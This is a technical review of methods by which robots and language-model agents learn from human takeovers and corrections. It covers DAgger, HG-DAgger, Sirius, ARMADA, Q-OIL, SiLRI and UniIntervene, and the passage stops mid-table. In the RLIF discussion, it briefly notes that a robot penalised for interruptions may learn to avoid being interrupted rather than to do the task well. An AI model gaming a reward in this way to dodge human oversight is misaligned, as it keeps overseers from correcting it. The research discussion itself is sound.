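When a person takes over from a robot, the current task gets done, but the takeover helps with later tasks only if training makes good use of the recording. Roboticists have worked on this for well over a decade. Their methods differ mainly in who decides when the person steps in and which recorded steps the robot learns from. All of them try to address how quickly mistakes can multiply when a robot learns by copying people.

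### Why good demonstrations aren't enough

A robot that learns by copying fails once a small mistake takes it somewhere its teacher never went. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect expert, itself a program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up right against one, where the expert had never been, and often got stuck there. Training the copy on more recordings of the expert didn't fix this.

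The damage has an upper limit. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert visits. Then, by a theorem of Ross and Bagnell,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*.

The square appears because the copy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and each first mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

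With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, a robot that always stayed in familiar situations would get one step wrong per attempt on average. The formula allows up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong steps, which is all of them, so it guarantees nothing here. Suppose instead that the robot gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it gets through step *t* without a mistake is 0.99*ᵗ*, and adding up the chances of being wrong at each of the 100 steps gives about 37 wrong steps. Ross and colleagues cite a milder example, in which a second mistake can cancel the first, and the formula for that example gives about 29.

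Mistakes growing with the square of the task's length are easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1%, the robot that never recovers gets about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. Most real robots do better than this because many small errors are harmless. But in some problems mistakes do grow this fast, so nobody can prove a better general limit for pure copying without further assumptions.

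### DAgger: labelling the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the robot gets itself into.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy trains on the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task. In early rounds, the expert's choice can replace the policy's at randomly chosen steps, so that the attempt doesn't go hopelessly wrong.
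3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action she would have taken.
4. These answers join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The guarantee now grows in proportion to the length of the task:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *uTε′* + a constant.

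Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If each mistake takes one step to repair, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds 1 to the total cost, apart from the constant. If each mistake takes five steps to repair, it adds 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles these figures.

This result depends on several assumptions. The most important in practice is that mistakes can be repaired. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. The error rate *ε′* also differs from *ε*, because it is the lowest rate a single policy could achieve across all the situations that the successive policies got into. Those situations are probably harder than the ones in the expert's demonstrations, so comparing the two formulas at 1% each favors DAgger. The proof also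 needs a training loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. The number of rounds it requires grows roughly with *uT*, even if each round includes unlimited attempts.

DAgger nevertheless worked well in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. When a policy was trained only on a human player's laps, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps were used. With DAgger and one lap of labels per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

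Labelling is hard on people, though. A robot that acts 20 times a second produces 600 situations in a 30-second task, and a person would have to estimate the right arm movement in each of them, for every attempt (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*).

### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

Giving the labels live isn't much easier. If the person's steering never reaches the wheels, she can't feel whether it's right, and if control switches at random between her and the policy, the car seems to respond late and she may overcorrect. It is also unsafe to let a half-trained policy drive with nobody in full control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets a human decide when control switches (HG stands for "human-gated").

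1. A first policy trains on demonstrations.
2. The policy drives while the person watches.
3. When she judges that the car has got into an unsafe situation, she takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control.
4. The steps she controlled join the training data. The policy's own steps don't.
5. A new policy trains on the enlarged collection, and the loop starts again from step 2.

The test was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then trained on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues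 warn that these drives were too short for statistical conclusions. The last HG-DAgger round collected fewer than 2,000 actions because the policy was driving safely without help, an early, though incidental, sign that interventions were becoming less frequent.

HG-DAgger also recorded the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, measured by how much its several neural networks disagreed. Kelly and colleagues used the average uncertainty at the later takeovers as a threshold. When they started the simulated car in situations where uncertainty was above the threshold, it crashed about 12 times as often per metre as when they started it below. They suggested that a future system could use this threshold to hand over control automatically. Their own system relied on the driver to detect danger, and they acknowledged that this doesn't suit tasks in which people can't react quickly enough.

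### Intervention-weighted regression: keeping the robot's steps

Many steering angles will keep a car on the road, but some tasks have bottlenecks, short stretches where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as pushing a coffee pod into its holder. Mandlekar and colleagues studied such tasks and argue that HG-DAgger is wrong to discard the robot's own steps. A policy trained without them may behave quite differently from the one the person corrected, and so make new mistakes for which it has no corrections. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both the robot's steps and the person's corrections.

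1. A first policy trains on 30 demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task while a person watches the video in a web browser. To take over, she holds down a button on her smartphone and moves the phone through the air, and the arm follows.
3. The software stores the steps under human control in one dataset and the rest in another.
4. A new policy trains on equal numbers of steps from the two datasets.
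5. The operator repeats steps 2 to 4 twice more, for three rounds in all.

If the robot controlled 9,000 steps and the person 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. Human steps cluster around the bottlenecks, so the bottlenecks get the extra weight.

In the comparison, every method after the first row received about the same number of additional human-controlled steps:

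| Training | Success at threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Success at loading a coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| The same plus further demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, HG-DAgger's takeovers improved the robot's performance no more than ordinary demonstrations did. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their own method to the data HG-DAgger had collected, success rose to 87.3%, so the recordings were not the problem. Adding the robot's steps without the equal sampling didn't help, with success at 74.7%, so the balance seems to have made the difference.

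The researchers ran all of these experiments in simulation because the pandemic kept them away from their robot arms. The figures are success rates, not intervention rates, and each comes from the best of several saved versions of the policy, which inflates the results for every method.

### Sirius: weighting steps by when they happened

Sirius, the system behind the gear-insertion example, took its half share for takeovers from intervention-weighted regression and added the rule that discards the last robot steps before each one. Steps after the operator returns control count as normal again. Liu and colleagues sort the data into four groups and give every step in a group the same weight:

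weight = the group's intended share of training ÷ its share of the recording.

In an invented recording, the weights might work out like this:

| Group | Share of the recording | Intended share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| The 15 robot steps before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |

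Liu and colleagues' method keeps human demonstrations at their natural share of the training examples, whereas intervention-weighted regression dilutes them by grouping them with the robot's own steps. In simulated tests, the policy did best when takeovers made up half of the training examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and that a larger one leaves too little variety. The policy also did worse when any one group of examples lost its special treatment.

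The experiments followed a fixed schedule:

1. An operator records 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task, and a first policy trains on them.
2. The robot works under supervision until the number of human-controlled steps reaches a third of the number in the demonstrations.
3. A new policy trains on the weighted data, then goes to work in its turn.
4. After three rounds, the takeovers contain about as many steps as the original demonstrations.

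Over these rounds, the human's share of the steps fell in all four tasks, two simulated and two on a real arm, and it fell further than with intervention-weighted regression. In the simulated nut-assembly task, the operator also took over less often per attempt and for shorter periods. Liu and colleagues report an advantage in success rate over intervention-weighted regression of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm, although the real-arm figures come from one training run per method and 32 attempts each.

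Each round is designed to include roughly the same number of human-controlled steps, so the human share falls because the robot does more work before the operator reaches her quota. This is progress, since the same amount of steering covers more tasks, but in round three she still steers about as much as in round one and has to watch for longer.

More tasks also produce more recordings, most of which show the robot working without trouble. In the two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues kept only 500 attempts, about 15% of the data for nut assembly, and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policies performed at least as well as those trained on all the data and trained twice as fast, so robots apparently learn little more from extra recordings of successes that needed no help.

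Because each original task had only one operator, Liu and colleagues later recruited 12 students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. Each student recorded 50 demonstrations of simulated nut assembly and then supervised 150 attempts. They controlled the robot for an average of 32% of steps, with a range of 19% to 57%, and took over between 1.8 and more than 5 times per attempt. Policies trained on one person's data succeeded in 44.8% to 72.7% of attempts.

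The supervisor therefore affects both the intervention rate and what the robot learns. A 38-point gap between supervisors is large enough to hide the effect of a round of training if different people supervise before and after it. Pooling data from all the students gave worse results than using only the best group's data, so more variety didn't make up for weaker teaching. The study covered one round of supervised work, so it can't show whether the intervention rate would have fallen for all 12.

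### ARMADA: calling a person when an attempt looks unfamiliar

Every takeover method so far needs someone to watch the robot all the time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) replaces this watching with a failure detector called FLOAT. The robot then requests a takeover itself, and several robots can share operators.

FLOAT compares the current attempt with the demonstrations. The policy already turns each camera image into a list of numbers that summarises it, and FLOAT uses these lists to measure how different two images are. It then matches the whole sequence of images so far to each demonstration in the way that makes the total difference smallest, a calculation known as optimal transport. The FLOAT index is this total for the closest demonstration, so it is high when no demonstration resembles the attempt.

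The system sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the index values from successful attempts, so it needs no recordings of failures. Matching whole sequences also makes it less sensitive to a single odd image than detectors that check one moment at a time.

Sometimes the alarm comes too late for a takeover to be much use. If the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, steering the arm won't get them back in. This is the case in which DAgger's guarantee breaks down, because one wrong action has ruined the task. ARMADA handles it by rewinding, so its loop is longer than the earlier ones:

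1. A first policy trains on 50 demonstrations.
2. The robots work without supervision while FLOAT computes the index for each attempt.
3. When the index exceeds the threshold, the robot puts a request in a queue, and the system assigns the oldest request to an operator who is free.
4. If the situation is beyond repair, the software finds the latest moment at which the index was no more than a fifth of its current value. The arm returns to its position at that moment, and a person puts the objects back.
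5. The operator takes over, gets the robot past the difficulty and returns control.
6. The recordings join the demonstrations, and the policy trains again.

Yu and colleagues tested this on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The robot worked on each task in three stages and was retrained after the first and second. At every stage, it made 30 attempts to calibrate the detector and 30 more to test it and collect training data.

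FLOAT's reported average accuracy is nearly 95%, more than 20% better than the best earlier detector tested. Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful ones that didn't. In a separate comparison with two other detectors, FLOAT scored 94.5% on the marble task but only 80.2% on the mug task, where it missed about 22% of the failures. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%, so the reported average probably comes from different attempts.

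Missed failures reduce the number of requests for help, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fall in interventions, because the robots' success rate also rose by 25.9% on average over the three stages.

The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius on the same tasks. ARMADA had further to fall because it started from a higher rate, as rewinding calls for more human help at first. Yu and colleagues' summary of "greater than 2× reduction" compares the sizes of the two falls, and doesn't mean that ARMADA ended up needing half as much help. For example, if ARMADA had started at 45% and Sirius at 30% (invented figures), the published falls would leave them almost level, at 21.7% and 21.2%. The claim of a more than fourfold increase in success also compares improvements.

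Yu and colleagues ran both systems in this comparison, and developers tend to know best how to get good results from their own. Sirius hardly improved at hanging the mug or folding the towel, which they plausibly attribute to failures that nobody could repair from the controls, such as a mug lying on its side. ARMADA's gains also shrank noticeably when they removed rewinding. Some of ARMADA's advantage therefore comes from a person setting the mug upright so that the operator can show a good recovery.

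### The errors and the work that remained

Some failures persisted after two rounds of retraining, and Yu and colleagues trace them mostly to perception. The policy misjudged how far the mug had turned, or how deep the gripper sat on the cup of marbles. More takeovers may not help. If two mug angles look the same to the policy but call for different corrections, it cannot tell which correction to apply. A better camera angle or vision model might help more than another hundred corrections. When the policy has enough information but the operator's actions are poor, reinforcement learning from takeovers is another way to improve it.

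FLOAT also makes mistakes. It raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it then hung successfully, and in another attempt it reported an early failure only after a delay. It reacts only after an attempt has strayed from the demonstrations, so it can't warn of an imminent collision. It also can't supervise a robot on a task without demonstrations of that task.

Someone also has to stay near the robots to pick up marbles and put mugs back. Existing automatic reset methods handle only simple, reversible actions, such as picking up an object and putting it down. Yu and colleagues call their arrangement a practical but temporary solution.

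ARMADA mainly reduces the time operators spend watching robots, and may not give them less to do overall. In another experiment, three robots folded towels at once in 20-minute sessions, amid different distracting objects. They produced more than twice as much takeover data as a single robot did in the same time, and the retrained policies became steadily better at folding towels in a setting they hadn't encountered. The operators spent more of each session controlling the robots, which Yu and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency.

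## What can an agent learn from corrections that are themselves flawed?

HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius all train a robot to copy what the operator did after taking over, so the robot also learns the operator's mistakes. Researchers have since measured how good people's corrections are, and some newer methods use reinforcement learning to learn from poor ones. Others have a second learning agent make some of the corrections.

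### How people correct a robot

For *Q-OIL*, eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every action by how long the task would take after it.

People stepped in after the value had levelled off or dropped, even though the robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. The rule that best fitted the recordings is that people take over when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over the previous nine steps, on a scale where success is worth 1.

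That rule is still a weak predictor. On recordings the researchers had held back, it caught 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms were right. A rule that looks only at the robot's latest action caught 45%, with 11% of its alarms right, and random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The set-up may also explain part of the result, because the participants may have been told when to step in. The researchers introduced them to an intervention protocol and describe the participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

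The corrections were only somewhat better than the actions they replaced. The operator's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, where chance would give 50%. The task would take 3.16 times as many steps after a typical corrective action as after the best available one, compared with 1.91 times for actions in people's ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the arm lost progress on the task.

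Some of these corrections may be better than they look. The reference policy learned its own way of doing each task, so its value estimates could be too low for a sound approach it never tried. The participants also steered with a simplified control that couldn't rotate the gripper freely.

### What happens when a robot copies them

DAgger's guarantee limits only how much worse the robot can do than the expert, so a robot trained by a poor expert may still perform poorly. Giving takeovers extra weight, as Sirius does, also gives extra weight to the operator's mistakes.

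Even two good corrections can conflict. *Q-OIL* reports that its finished policies tended to prefer different actions from the operator's, and suggests that the policies and the operator had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A robot trained to copy both may reach for a point between them.

The problem is worse on a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities had operators use motion capture and a virtual-reality headset to take over a humanoid's whole body, including its hands. Operators first have to match their pose to the robot's, usually when the robot is already close to failing. Even skilled operators began by hesitating or pulling the hand back, and HG-DAgger trained the policy to imitate these movements along with the rest of the correction. On both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and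 putting bread in a toaster, that policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated.

Copying does get faster results at first. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared HG-DAgger with three reinforcement-learning methods on real robot arms. HG-DAgger was noticeably ahead in the first ten minutes, but then stalled. In one task, hanging a Chinese knot (a soft ornament) on a small hook, people themselves need several attempts. As more of these clumsy corrections entered the training data, HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 40%.

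### Judging corrections by their results

HIL-SERL, a method by Luo, Xu and colleagues that later work often uses as a baseline, treats corrections as experience for reinforcement learning. It records every step in one store and also puts the operator's steps in a second store, which holds the demonstrations. Training draws on both stores, so it uses the operator's steps more often than it otherwise would.

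The robot doesn't copy those steps. Instead, a network called a critic learns to estimate the value of each action in each situation. Its training target is

value of an action = *r* + *γ* × value of the next action,

where *r* is the reward, which in these tasks usually arrives only on success, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Repeated updates carry the value of success backwards along the actions that led to it, and the policy shifts towards actions with high values. A correction that led nowhere ends up with a low value. If a roundabout correction did lead to success, the robot can learn from it and still find a shorter way.

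The drawback is that the critic can't judge actions well until the robot has succeeded and failed often enough, which can take very long in a large workspace. When Zhao and colleagues let the arm rotate freely and moved objects by up to 30 cm, HIL-SERL never learned to hang the knot on its own.

RLIF, by Luo, Dong and colleagues, treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. The same backward updates then lower the value of the actions leading up to it. However, if people react to a stall rather than a single bad action, the penalty comes late, so it is weaker for the original mistake and also applies to harmless steps in between. A robot that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it also has an incentive to avoid interruptions in ways other than doing the job well.

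### A bonus for the correction but not for the mistake

*Q-OIL* takes the opposite approach and adds a small bonus, *b*, to every step that the operator controls. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what she tried without committing it to her exact movements. With an ordinary critic, the target would be

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *bI* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, *I* is 1 if the operator was in control and 0 otherwise, *s′* is the next situation, and *a′* is the action the policy would take there.

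This target has a serious flaw, because it can raise the value of a mistake that leads to a correction. Suppose the robot drops a peg and the operator spends 20 steps picking it up. The study used a bonus of 0.025 per step and, in most experiments, a *γ* of 0.99. If the policy has learned to act as the operator did, the bonuses ahead are worth about 0.46 at the start of the takeover. The critic multiplies that value by 0.99 and credits it to the previous action, so dropping the peg gains about 0.45, nearly half the reward for completing the task.

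*Q-OIL* therefore trains two critics:

*Q*_task(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γQ*_task(*s′*, *a′*)

*Q*_opt(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *bI* + *γQ*_task(*s′*, *a′*)

The policy follows *Q*_opt, the optimistic estimate. But both targets take the value of the future from *Q*_task, which contains no bonuses, so the 0.025 bonus on each of the operator's 20 steps doesn't raise the value of earlier steps. For the dropped peg, *I* is 0, so the two targets are identical and the mistake gets no bonus. The method also trains the policy to copy the operator's actions, with a small fixed weight.

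The researchers showed the difference on a 20 × 20 grid that an agent had to cross with help from an unreliable expert. With one critic, every square the agent had visited came to have a high value, and the agent got stuck, whereas with two critics, the values increased towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

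The bonus should matter less as the operator intervenes less, because bonus steps become a smaller part of the recordings. The old bonus steps stay in the recordings, though, so in a short training run some of the pull towards early corrections will remain.

### How well it worked

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. *Q-OIL* reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF didn't learn the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

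The three tasks on a real robot arm were dropping a pen into a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than with other reinforcement-learning methods and almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training. If she knew which method was running, her expectations could have affected how often she stepped in.

The clearest evidence comes from a two-armed robot, because the method it was compared with there was essentially the same one without the bonus:

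| Task | Bonus | Full task completed | Human-controlled steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | No | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| | Yes | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | No | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |
| | Yes | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |

The backpack result is too large to be chance, but ten attempts per method are too few to rule out chance in the coffee result. On the backpack task, the number of takeovers fell from 36 to 17, more steeply than the share of human-controlled steps, so each takeover probably lasted longer. These intervention rates were all measured during training. A robot that learns sooner gets stuck less often in the same number of steps, so a lower rate is partly another measure of faster learning.

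The study also gives a reason to distrust experiments with simulated users who never make mistakes. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated operator always succeeded, but *Q-OIL*'s advantage tended to be larger with less skilled operators. The ranking also depended on the rule for when the simulated operator stepped in. Under the stall rule, the six methods ranked exactly as they did with real people, while a rule based on single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. Six methods and four people are a small test of the stall rule, but the results show that the choice of simulated user can change which method performs best.

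### Copying the operator only where she is reliable

People are more reliable in some parts of a task than in others. Zhao and colleagues compared 20 demonstrations of hanging the knot. The operator picked it up in much the same way each time, but her movements varied widely near the hook. Their method, SiLRI, has the robot copy her where she is consistent and rely on the critic elsewhere.

A separate network learns the operator's average action in each situation and how much her actions vary there. The policy then trains to minimise

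[−*Q* + *λ* × (distance from her average action)²] ÷ (*λ* + 1),

where *Q* is the critic's value for the policy's action. The number *λ* sets how strongly the robot should copy, and a further network learns it for each situation. It rises while the policy's action is further from hers than her own variability allows, and decays once the policy is within that range. At *λ* = 3, copying gets three quarters of the weight. In the task of opening a cabinet, the average *λ* rose above 1 early in training and settled at around 0.3, which leaves copying with less than a quarter.

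SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. In the final test, it hung the knot in all 15 attempts, compared with 8 for HG-DAgger and none for HIL-SERL. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI succeeded in only 8 of 15 attempts. On the bin-closing task, a robot trained with a fixed copying weight learned just as fast at first, but its performance dropped as flawed corrections accumulated.

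However, an operator can be consistently wrong, for example by always gripping the spoon too low, and a good operator can be inconsistent by switching between two grips that both work. In the only test that varied the operator, two people of different skill trained a robot to push a T-shaped block. Near the end of training, SiLRI averaged around 74% success and HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with a much wider spread between the two operators under HG-DAgger.

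Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, compare the operator with the robot directly. At a takeover, their system records both her action and the one the policy had proposed, which most takeover recordings leave out. Training pulls the policy towards her action and away from its own rejected one. The strength of the pull depends on a gate, which trains towards

σ(*Q*(her action) − *Q*(the policy's present action)),

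where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As the policy catches up with the operator, the gate closes. It doesn't close far, though. When the two actions are equally good, the formula gives 0.5, and if all values lie between 0 and 1, as the reward suggests, it can't go below 0.27. Mo and colleagues report faster learning and less intervention than with earlier methods on three real tasks, one of which was moving a bag of sand.

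*ROVE* separates the good and bad parts of a single takeover. Its training data mark when the operator stops adjusting to the robot's pose and starts making steady progress. Each ordinary step is worth −1 point and a failure −500, and the end of the adjustment counts as a failure. The critic therefore learns to give the adjustment a low value and the recovery that follows a much higher one.

Averaging over all attempts would still undervalue situations from which people sometimes recover well. The critic's training therefore gives more weight to outcomes above its estimate than to outcomes below it. Suppose half the attempts from some position end at −100 and half at −600, for an average of −350. With nine times the weight on outcomes above the estimate, the estimate settles at −150, close to what a good recovery achieves. Over three rounds of work and retraining, success rose from 45.0%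 to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster.

*ROVE* also did better on average than Recap, the method behind Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robot. Recap uses a value function too, but *ROVE* groups it with methods that assume a correction is a good action. That assumption seems more reasonable for an arm with a simple gripper than for a humanoid with two dexterous hands.

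These methods all depend on the critic's accuracy, but the critic is least accurate early in training, when people intervene most. That is a good reason for the agent to start by copying the operator, even a mediocre one.

### When the operator should hold back

Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning and made the policy too dependent on help. HIL-SERL suffered particularly, because its critic discovers that an action leads nowhere only if the robot gets to carry it through. They wrote a procedure for their operators:

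1. Control the robot completely for the first three to five attempts.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes off course twice at the same place, step in on the next attempt where the error begins.
4. After five failed attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

This procedure asks people to do the opposite of what the *Q-OIL* participants did, who took over because the robot had stalled. It also deals with the credit-assignment problem, because by the third attempt the operator knows where the trouble starts and can correct the cause before its consequences appear.

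The advice is based on laboratory experience rather than an experiment comparing operators who followed the procedure with those who didn't. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody can follow it strictly. Because the procedure itself calls for fewer interventions, it lowers the intervention rate whether or not the robot has improved. It suits a training bench with limits on how far the arm can move, but not a robot that is serving customers, which can't be left to fail so that it can learn.

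### Passing the correcting to a second agent

The other way to deal with imperfect and expensive human corrections is to need fewer of them. *UniIntervene* adds a second learning agent to HIL-SERL that watches the first and takes over when it stalls. The rule for taking over is very similar to how the *Q-OIL* participants behaved. In effect, the second agent steps in when a weighted average of the last eight changes in value falls below 0.005 per step. A task would take 200 steps at that pace, whereas the two successful attempts that Deng and colleagues analyse took 42 and 95.

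The second agent then searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations per task, each paired with a better situation that the robot reached later in the same attempt. It finds the stored situation most similar to the present one and steers the robot toward the better situation paired with it, producing eight corrective movements at a time. The operator steps in if that fails or the robot is about to do something unsafe.

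Deng and colleagues report 57% less human intervention than with HIL-SERL, measured as the share of steps under human control, and an 8.6% higher success rate, a gain of seven percentage points. Both percentages are relative changes. Neither includes the recordings that the second agent had to learn from beforehand.

Because the second agent finishes learning before the robot starts on the task, its help can't adapt as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* replaces it with a scheduler that learns while the robot works. At each decision point, the scheduler gives control to the robot's own policy, to a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, or to a program that carries out the task from ready-made movements. It receives a small penalty whenever it chooses either kind of help.

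A scheduler like this could keep choosing the reliable program and never detect that the policy had improved. The system therefore automates the advice to hold back by periodically making the policy work alone for a set number of steps. If the policy keeps up with the demonstration and stays near its path several times in a row, the next test is longer.

### Fewer errors, or fewer human repairs?

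Across five real tasks, *UniIntervene++* cut human control to 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Average success after training was 89.67%, against 83.67%. But the robot still got help on 56.04% of its steps. Since

human-controlled share = share of steps with any help × people's part of that help,

the comparison comes out as 56.04% × 1.4% for *UniIntervene++* and 54.03% × 100% for HIL-SERL. The two robots got help for about as much of their training. What changed was who provided it.

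The policy made fewer errors over time. On one task, moving a ring, its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33% during training, and its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. But HIL-SERL's policy reached 83.33% on the same task with a person making the corrections. Most of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the automated help, whose main benefit is that it spares the operator the work of correcting the policy.

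The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the same laboratory got very different results for HIL-SERL in its two papers. Three tasks appear in both, under the same names and on the same model of arm. The table gives the share of training steps under human control:

| Task | HIL-SERL, June 2026 | HIL-SERL, October 2026 | UniIntervene, June 2026 | UniIntervene, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
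| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 39.65% | 15.8% | 15.80% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.11% | 10.9% | 10.90% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.57% | 24.1% | 32.30% |

On the whiteboard, the operator's share under HIL-SERL doubled. A different operator, set-up or idea of when to step in could explain that, and any of these could outweigh the effect of a new method. UniIntervene's figures for the tube and the whiteboard are identical in both papers, which suggests that they come from the same runs. If so, the October comparison uses old results for UniIntervene and new results for HIL-SERL. UniIntervene also lost its advantage in success rate, with both methods averaging 83.67% in October.

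Some of the human work has also moved to an earlier stage. Without its ready-made program, *UniIntervene++* had a success rate of zero on the two tasks tested, the same as with no help at all. The program contains knowledge of how to do each task, which someone presumably had to supply before training, and the intervention rate doesn't include that effort.

A second agent's corrections can be flawed too. AutoSERL, another automated system in the October comparison, once steered a straying robot back to the demonstrated path, but the gripper had closed without catching the ring, so the arm finished the movement empty. The ready-made program in *UniIntervene++* can reopen the gripper and try again, but it relies on cameras to locate the ring, and finishing its plan doesn't guarantee that the task succeeded. A person therefore still has to be on call, and the 0.77% doesn't include any time that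 person spends watching.

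## How does a language-model agent carry a correction into later tasks?

A language-model agent can keep a correction, such as the one about leftover debugging files, as text, but the correction changes later work only if several steps succeed. The software around the model must detect that a message contains a correction, decide whether to keep it after the current task, and set its scope, meaning the projects, people and situations it covers. It must then store the correction, retrieve it when a relevant task comes up, and get the agent to apply it.

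### Learning from a user's edits

Some corrections come without an explanation, as when a person rewrites a writing assistant's draft and sends it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning from these rewrites. Its framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a user's changes reflect a hidden preference that may depend on the context. Its algorithm, CIPHER, infers preferences from the changes, then retrieves and combines those that seem relevant to a new piece of writing.

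Edit distance measures the user's effort as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the agent's draft into her version. Changing "Best regards" to "Best" gives a distance of eight, and accepting a draft unchanged gives zero. If the agent learns, the edit distance per draft should fall.

Learning from edits suits writing tasks well because people edit drafts anyway, so the agent doesn't have to ask them for anything more. But edit distance doesn't measure the thought behind an edit. Adding "not" to a contract clause takes four characters but may follow an hour of reading. CIPHER beat the baselines on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user in both, and Gao and colleagues left testing with people to later work.

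### Deciding what should last

Even users who correct an agent in words rarely say how long the correction should apply. TellOnce, the add-on for coding agents, first checks the user's message on its own and, when in doubt, treats it as a possible correction. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what "that" or "again" refers to. A language model then proposes what the user rejected, what she still accepts and what she wants the agent to do from now on, supporting this with exact quotations from her message. TellOnce checks the proposal against her original words and the existing rules before changing anything.

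Suppose the user once asked for concise answers. "Be detailed this time" is a one-time exception to that request, while "from now on, be more detailed" replaces it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for that project only.

Zhou and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions with known answers. The software saved none of the 48 that applied only to the current task, and it held back all 24 that left unclear when the behaviour should start. It saved 113 of the 120 that should have lasted, but two automatic judges agreed that the saved rule kept the intended behaviour, scope and trigger in only 105 of the 120. About one lasting correction in eight was therefore lost or distorted before the agent could follow it. Results also varied by model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

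*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that groups repeated corrections of the same behaviour and turns each group into one short command. It records who gave each correction. It also learns from the agent's failed tool calls, for instance when a retry with different settings succeeds, so the user doesn't have to point out every mistake.

### Having a rule and following it

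To measure how often agents ignore corrections that they have stored, Zhou and colleagues went through about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, and left the relevant preference out of each task's instructions. The remaining 123 cases supplied the memories and rules. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

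| What the agent had | Checks passed |
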